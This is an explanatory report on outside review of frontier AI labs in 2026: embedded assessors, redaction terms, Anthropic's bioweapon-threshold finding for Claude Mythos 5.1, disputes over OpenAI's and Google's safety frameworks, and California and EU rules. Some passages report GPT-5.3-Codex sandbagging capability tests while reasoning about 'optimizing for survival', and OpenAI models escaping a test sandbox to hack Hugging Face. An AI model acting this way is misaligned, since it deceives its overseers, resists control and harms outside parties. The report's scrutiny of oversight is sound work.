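The other three have narrower jobs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics said the arrangement fell well short of that. Assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standard exists yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The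 restriction on conversations seems more damaging, because an assessor who hasn't heard about a problem is unlikely to request the right document.

### Who can redact, delay or veto

Earlier reviews gave companies a great deal of control. OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the gpt-oss tests, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the staff survey. The terms of the 2026 arrangements vary widely:

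| Review | Can the company block publication? | Redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May | No, but a company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information | Companies could remove any non-public information about themselves; METR noted this only if it was highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Yes, if a conclusion depends on non-public information | OpenAI reviewed the text for confidential material |
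| METR inside Anthropic, October | No | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio's review for Anthropic, October | Yes | Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, November | Not Apollo's overall conclusions | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI can also ask its embedded assessors to delay publication. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

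An evaluator's right to tell readers about redactions matters almost as much as the developer having no veto. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring that ended in August, METR and the research group Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers of such a summary can't tell whether it leaves out a trade secret or a serious flaw. With Anthropic's sabotage report, by contrast, METR (2026) could see all five redacted passages and tell readers that disclosing them would not have significantly improved public understanding of the risk.

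Companies can also influence a review without using formal power. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the Frontier Risk Report. It offered companies the silent exit partly for this reason, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour helps readers judge them, but a reviewer has little bargaining power when it needs the company's permission to return the next year.

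A company that can't veto a report still influences it by choosing which questions to agree to. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover the company's safety practices, so METR could in principle check whether Anthropic elicits its models' abilities as thoroughly as it claims.

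## Outside review of the chemical and biological finding for Claude Mythos 5.1

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, METR tested its ability to do AI research. Anthropic disclosed no comparable outside assessment of its finding on chemical and biological weapons. In a post on the forum LessWrong, independent reviewers examined the public evidence for that finding. They agreed that the model probably falls short of the relevant threshold, but thought that the finding depended too much on a few experts and that one automated test may have understated the model's ability.

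### The threshold for replacing scarce experts

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon. Anthropic cannot say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 does this, but treats the model as though it does. The dispute is about the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

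The CB-2 threshold used to be easier to reach. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it once covered models that could "significantly help" such teams, and Anthropic changed this to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. When Anthropic released the previous model, Mythos 5, it wrote that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the old wording, that would be hard to distinguish from crossing the threshold. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Mowshowitz thinks replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic now considers only that one.

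### How Anthropic reached its finding

Anthropic used two automated tests for CB-2, both developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In the test that the reviewers criticised, a person or model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed experiment. The person or model must then predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno has given this test to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology.

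Anthropic set two thresholds for the RNA task, a mean score above the 75th percentile of those people and a mean score above the best of them. Mythos 5.1 passed the first threshold on both prediction and design. On prediction, it also beat the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person. The model passed the only threshold on the second Dyno test.

Anthropic regards these skills as necessary but not sufficient for designing a novel weapon, so the good results did not settle the question. To answer it, Anthropic relied on people who had worked with the model.

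Experts in biology and chemistry developed scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. None gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a 0. The experts also reported that the model rarely had new ideas, made overly optimistic plans, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

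A defensive planning exercise is harder to reconcile with the finding. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, an outside partner, asked five teams to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with a skilled language model user. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

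Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, though the specialists kept a modest edge, and Anthropic agreed. This is some evidence that a model can replace specialists, which is what CB-2 is about. It is limited because there were only five teams, they wrote plans but did no laboratory work, and nothing suggests that the specialists were among the few best in the world. The exercise also shows that much may depend on having a skilled user beside the biologist.

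Anthropic's red teaming sessions with experts and non-experts also had an elicitation problem. Participants generally used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, which still occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic suspects that this version also had somewhat worse judgment than the final model. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its conclusion, with modestly less confidence. Removing refusals was the right choice for such a test, but it may have made the model look less capable in other ways.

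Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 stricter biological safeguards than weaker models such as Claude Opus 5, even though it had judged both Mythos models to be below CB-2. If the safeguards work, they make an error in that finding less dangerous. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, before either model came out, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its platforms for human feedback, which about 50,000 people could use. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

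### Few experts and no independent assessment

The reviewers estimated that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and noted that only three covered chemical weapons. If a third of all suitable chemists would have rated the model 4, the chance that none of three chosen at random would do so is about 30%, compared with about 2% for ten.

The disagreement among the chemists adds to the doubt. One rated the model 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, while the other two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The chemist who gave the 0 may have tried a harder problem or been less skilled at eliciting useful answers. The higher ratings are more informative about what a capable attacker could extract.

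More experts would help now, but the reviewers also pointed out that human tests take a long time and may not keep up with new models. They were concerned that Anthropic had apparently added no automated test for CB-2 since publishing the Claude Opus 4.8 system card on May 28. The two Dyno tests could not rule out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, so a harder automated test would have been useful.

The reviewers most strongly criticized Anthropic for disclosing no third-party assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other risks. METR had also seen non-public material when it reviewed the AI research section of February's Risk Report.

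Dyno graded the RNA task, Frontier Design Group worked on the planning exercise, and some of the experts came from outside Anthropic. But each supplied only part of the biological evidence, and Anthropic decided what to conclude from all of it. An independent assessor could have read the unpublished results and judged whether they supported that conclusion. Such a review matters most when a finding depends on judgment, as this one did.

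### The budget for the RNA task

People had at most two to three hours for the RNA task. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a GPU (a chip suited to machine learning) and up to one million tokens. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that people had received 2 to 10 times the model's resources.

Those prices give a higher ratio. Two hours at $150 cost $300 and three hours at $250 cost $750, which is 6 to 15 times $50. The reviewers did not show their calculation, but a few different assumptions would change the result:

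| Assumption | Human cost | Model cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewers' prices, with people using the full time | $300–$750 | $50 | 6–15 |
| The model has $25 of other costs | $300–$750 | $75 | 4–10 |
| The model has $100 of other costs | $300–$750 | $150 | 2–5 |
| Half the tokens are input, at a lower price | $300–$750 | $30 | 10–25 |
| All eight attempts count as one budget | $300–$750 | $400 | 0.75–1.9 |

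Other costs of $25 to $100 would produce the reviewers' range. Two hours on one GPU probably cost much less than $100, but input tokens could make up the rest. According to IntuitionLabs, Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A model working with tools may process its earlier text again at every step. If the allowance covers only output tokens, 2.5 to 10 million input tokens would add $25 to $100. If it covers both input and output, the model's budget was worth less than $50 and the gap is wider than the reviewers thought.

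The reviewers' estimate of the human cost may also be too high. They used the pay of Anthropic's research scientists, but Dyno's participants may have earned less or finished early. At $100 an hour, a participant who finished in one hour would have cost only twice as much as the tokens.

Counting all eight attempts together removes most of the gap, but Anthropic compared the mean score with its marks, so the extra attempts could not raise the result. An attacker with a laboratory might be able to test all eight designs and keep the best.

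### Whether equal cost is the right standard

Equal cost is a sensible standard for predicting whether a company will replace employees with a model. Anthropic uses a looser standard in its threshold for AI research, where a cost is competitive if it is within a factor of five.

CB-2 has no such condition. It concerns a well-resourced team that would otherwise need one of a few specialists worldwide, and the team would probably have more trouble finding a willing specialist than paying one. Such a team would not stop at $50 of computation, or at $750, if another $5,000 produced a much better design. The test budget should therefore reflect what an attacker could plausibly spend, which is probably far more than three hours of an expert's pay.

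A budget based on equal cost would also change whenever prices did. Two months after releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cut the price of output tokens to $40 per million for the next version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The same $300 to $750 that bought 6 to 15 million output tokens now buys about 7.5 to 19 million, although the price cut does little to change what a rich attacker can do.

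Still, testing the model and people at equal cost shows how the model compares with an expert on a short task. Most participants could presumably have done better with a week, so the human scores are not an upper limit either. Anthropic could report this comparison alongside a second result with a much larger budget.

### What a plot of score against budget would settle

The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with more computation, or justify the current limit. They did not discuss a result Anthropic had already published from a second version of the task with a larger budget. In that version, the model had 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight graded reports on earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, while earlier models had made little or no progress on one of the prediction scores.

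This somewhat supports the suspicion of under-elicitation. But Anthropic changed the time, the tokens and the information at once, and the old reports may account for most of the gain.

Anthropic could isolate the effect of the token budget by running the original task with 250,000, one million, four million and 16 million tokens, raising the time limit along with the budget. If the average score stopped rising at one million, the budget was adequate, at least with those tools and that prompt. If it kept rising, the published score was too low, and the slope would help Anthropic estimate how large an elicitation margin it needs.

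Anthropic would also need to report how often the model used its full token budget. If most attempts ended after 300,000 tokens, a larger budget would change nothing unless Anthropic also prompted the model to keep working. Eight attempts per budget might also be too few to distinguish a small gain from luck.

The plot would not settle whether Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-2. Anthropic's finding relies on the model's weak ideas and poor judgment in open-ended work, so even a perfect score on the RNA task would be compatible with it. Anthropic says that better prompting and tools partly fix these weaknesses, but that gaps in ideas and knowledge remain "even with persistent effort". It does not say how large the improvement or the remaining gaps are. A plot of experts' ratings against the time they spent with the model, or against their skill in using it, would be more direct evidence about the finding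 than any RNA result.

### SecureBio's review and the next model

The reviewers proposed that an outside group see all the non-public data behind a finding, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions about the risk. They cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report for a description of how this could work, and they wanted similar assessments for major model releases.

SecureBio's October review was no substitute for an assessment of Mythos 5.1. The latest Risk Report covered Anthropic's models only up to July 15, about seven weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out. Anthropic also had to approve the text, so it could have blocked an unfavourable conclusion. When the August report appeared, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to demand an outside review.

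Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the LessWrong review. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a planning exercise that had 16 participants in each of two scenarios, whereas the one for Mythos 5.1 had nine people. Most participants said that without the model they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

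Mowshowitz agreed with the finding but asked what higher number would have changed it. He also doubted that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His discussion of the biological tests does not mention a change to the RNA budget or an independent assessment of the overall finding. Help Net Security names AISI, Frontier Design and METR as outside testers of the model but does not say which, if any, examined biology.

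## Disputes in 2026 over what the policies' wording requires

In three disputes over events in February 2026, critics argued about what a company's own safety framework required it to do, whereas the reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 questioned Anthropic's evidence. The critics accused OpenAI of skipping required safeguards and Google of relying on tests of an older system, and asked whether Anthropic should have covered a new model in its Risk Report. The charge against OpenAI has the best support in the published documents. California law now requires large developers to follow their frameworks, but no fine for breaking one is publicly known.

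### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a table that lists the risk from each dangerous capability beside the safeguards OpenAI requires. For a model with High capability in cybersecurity, these include safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers or works against them. In the risk column, OpenAI describes the danger from a model that can get around its controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI does not mention autonomy in the safeguards column.

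OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to pass the company's marks on all three of its hacking tests. For example, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while its predecessor completed eight. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High.

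The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this. In the model's system card, OpenAI had written that it "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

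This reading was important because OpenAI did not claim that its internal monitoring met the standard. OpenAI reviewed the model's activity inside the company only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it must show that its protections are sufficient.

The critics' reading is more natural, since the column that lists the requirements does not limit them to models with both High capability and long-range autonomy. Zach Stein-Perlman had read it their way in April 2025, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, though he added "probably". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was unambiguous. OpenAI's reading has some support too, because a safeguard against a danger that requires two abilities does little for a model that has only one. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a misalignment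 report as a potential response to long-range autonomy in a model with High capability, which also suggests that it had the combination in mind.

The framework also allows OpenAI to make this argument in a Safeguards Report, where "lack of autonomous capability" is one of the claims it can use to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. OpenAI could have written such a report for GPT-5.3-Codex and set out its evidence on autonomy, the limits of that evidence and the remaining risk. It avoided that step by making autonomy a condition for needing the safeguards.

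### The evidence on the model's autonomy

OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

Other findings in the system card are mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of whether a model can plan and carry out an attack in several stages. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove a lack of autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model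 had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

OpenAI applied different burdens of proof to hacking and autonomy. It could not rule out High hacking ability, so it acted as though the model had it. Its tests of autonomy were weaker, yet it treated a lack of evidence of autonomy as enough to proceed. If it had used the cautious rule for both, GPT-5.3-Codex would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards even under OpenAI's own reading of the clause.

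Apollo Research found that the model sometimes sandbagged on questions about its capabilities in fields such as biology and chemistry, even when the prompt gave it no goal that rewarded a low score. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. In the system card, OpenAI says it counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This provides a useful margin against refusals, but not against deliberately wrong answers.

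The dispute resumed in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The breach strengthens his case about the newer models but proves little about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could also argue that a hacking test is not "large-scale internal deployment", the only setting the clause mentions.

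Several experts went further and said that the models had reached the Critical threshold and that their development should therefore have been halted. Johnston agreed that this was the plain reading, but noted that one way to meet the threshold involves finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face met that condition. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold.

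In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use in which models had tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during training or testing, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the cost of the computation it monitors. OpenAI added much of the protection critics had found missing, but did not concede that its framework had required it. The public framework still contains the wording OpenAI calls ambiguous.

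### Google's updated Deep Think

Google's framework committed the company to testing a model when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the accuser in this dispute.

On February 12, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that uses more computation for reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run more safety evaluations and that these supported the release.

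Seven days after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model, and that people used it for that week while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The timing and the large jump in the score make this plausible but don't prove it.

Google's first answer is unsatisfying even if Deep Think did run on the old model, because more inference and perhaps better scaffolding would then have added 53.5 percentage points without any new training. Repeated attempts could explain a gain of that size. If Gemini 3 Pro had a 31.1% chance of solving each puzzle, five independent attempts would include at least one success 84.5% of the time. This calculation shows how much ability a test can miss when it allows too little computation, but not how Google achieved its score, because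 real puzzles differ in difficulty and Deep Think also has to recognise the right answer.

If extra inference helped as much on a hacking test, Google could not safely rely on the old result to release Deep Think unless it had tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar amount of inference or left a margin of more than 50 points.

Abstract puzzles do not test dangerous abilities, so the gains in biology or hacking could have been far smaller than the gain on the puzzles. When OpenAI tried other elicitation methods on its retrained gpt-oss model, none added more than four points in hacking. Google could learn the size of those gains only by measuring them, and a promise to retest after a material increase in performance is meant to ensure that it does.

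Google's second answer may mean that it ran the evaluations. In the clause as Gallagher quotes it, Google promised to run evaluations but did not specifically promise to publish them, so unpublished tests could satisfy it. The Midas Project's account gives no scores, inference budget or date for those tests, so outsiders can't tell whether Google kept its promise before the launch.

### Mythos Preview and the February Risk Report

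Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a Risk Report to cover all models that are public when the report is published, and any internal models that Anthropic determines could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Anthropic published the policy and its first Risk Report on February 24, 2026. On the same day, it gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview after a review of the model's alignment.

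When Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview in April, some readers noticed the matching dates and asked whether the February report should have covered the model. Anthropic had seen what it called "very significant capabilities progress" during training, so it probably knew that Mythos Preview was much stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, the public model whose risks the report assessed.

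Anthropic does not appear to have answered publicly. It could say that the report came out before the staff got access, or that it had not yet determined that the model posed greater risks. Either answer would fit the wording. The clause takes effect when Anthropic makes a determination, and it sets no deadline for making one.

There is also a good argument that the dates were a coincidence. If Anthropic had wanted to keep Mythos Preview out of the report, it could have given staff access a day later and avoided the question. A long report also needs a cut-off date, or its authors would have to revise it for every new model.

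Still, when people read in February that the risk from automated AI research was very low, that assessment was of a weaker model than the one Anthropic's staff were starting to use. An elicitation margin for Opus 4.6 could not cover Mythos Preview, a separate and more capable model. Anthropic could have told readers that such a model existed and that its assessment was unfinished. The question about February remains open, but the August Risk Report had an explicit cut-off of July 15, so readers at least know which models to expect in it.

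A numerical limit can be disputed in the same way. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for programming.

### What turns on the wording in California

These arguments have had legal weight since January 1, 2026, when California's Senate Bill 53 took effect. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. The state's Attorney General enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and private parties cannot sue over noncompliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence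 Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

The law requires developers to describe their thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors, but the summary of required contents in Mondaq lists no elicitation standard or minimum margin. A company that promises to use the best available scaffolds therefore takes on a duty that a company with a vaguer framework avoids. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance. An ambiguous clause makes a breach harder to prove and a claim of compliance harder to disprove.

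Companies can also choose which document the law applies to. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 before the law took effect. Gallagher says this framework is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. If so, Anthropic probably faces no fine over the Mythos Preview question, because the disputed clause is in the voluntary policy. OpenAI wrote its own companion document in May, months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

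Other parts of the law bear on each dispute. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. OpenAI presented its note in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card as a clarification, but a court that considered it a change might ask why OpenAI had not revised the framework. A developer must also publish its risk assessments when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, so Google's obligations could depend on whether Deep Think counted as either. Large developers must also regularly send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so the state may learn about a model such as Mythos Preview before the public does.

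The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the law's lack of detailed standards may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to write good ones. That is a reasonable argument for keeping particular scaffolds and pass marks out of a statute, but a weaker one for letting each company decide what its own ambiguous clauses mean.

### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 has become public for any of the three disputes. In February, the Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating OpenAI. In September, it announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach and served a subpoena, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

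California sued OpenAI on November 16. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and kept testing dangerous models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state seeks $2,500 per violation and a court order requiring better monitoring and secure testing environments.

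OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI developer had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The case could establish what OpenAI owed the public when it tested its models. But it concerns containment, so a ruling for California would not necessarily settle whether any company elicits its models' abilities thoroughly enough.

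OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure their true hacking ability. This was good elicitation, but it helped create the danger in this case. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require the company to report the breach, partly because the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation. The exclusion makes sense when dangerous behaviour stays inside a test, since developers should not hesitate to look for it, but much less sense once the model has attacked another company.

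OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had lobbied against the original law, as Fortune (2026) notes, and one expert thought a stricter version might also hold back its competitors. A monitoring requirement could make aggressive elicitation safer, but it would not require companies to do more of it.

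### The European standard for elicitation

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signatories promise at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which includes adjusting the inference budget, scaffolding and tools, and fine-tuning the model. Their elicitation must match what realistic attackers could do and minimise the risk of sandbagging. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must also include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment.

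OpenAI's promise in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to include "appropriate safety margins" closely follows this standard. Neither document contains a number, so a regulator would still have to decide what is appropriate. But to defend a release like Deep Think's under the Code, Google would have to show that its tests had used enough inference to match how people would use the new mode, not just say that the underlying model was old.

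Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models whether or not they sign. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than the maximum for a single violation in California. The EU does not appear to have fined any developer for poor elicitation so far.

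### What the new auditors will check

Six companies promised outside audits in a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each promised that, by the end of the month, they would have their own team and an outside auditor in place to monitor "model safety". By January 31, 2027, they are also to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

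An auditor with a mandate to monitor "model safety" could examine elicitation, but the announcement doesn't require it. The only stated purpose of the controls is to stop models from accessing digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways", which is a sensible response to the Hugging Face breach. An auditor could confirm that a company's test environment is secure without checking how many attempts the model got or whether it had enough computation to show what it can do.

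The companies will also hire their own auditors, who have no common standard for elicitation to apply. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the document requires so little. Gallagher compares this with financial auditing, where an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version of this system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and license private bodies to develop the technical methods.

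The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Binding rules could require auditors to inspect transcripts, inference budgets and the criteria a company set before testing, which the December announcement does not require.
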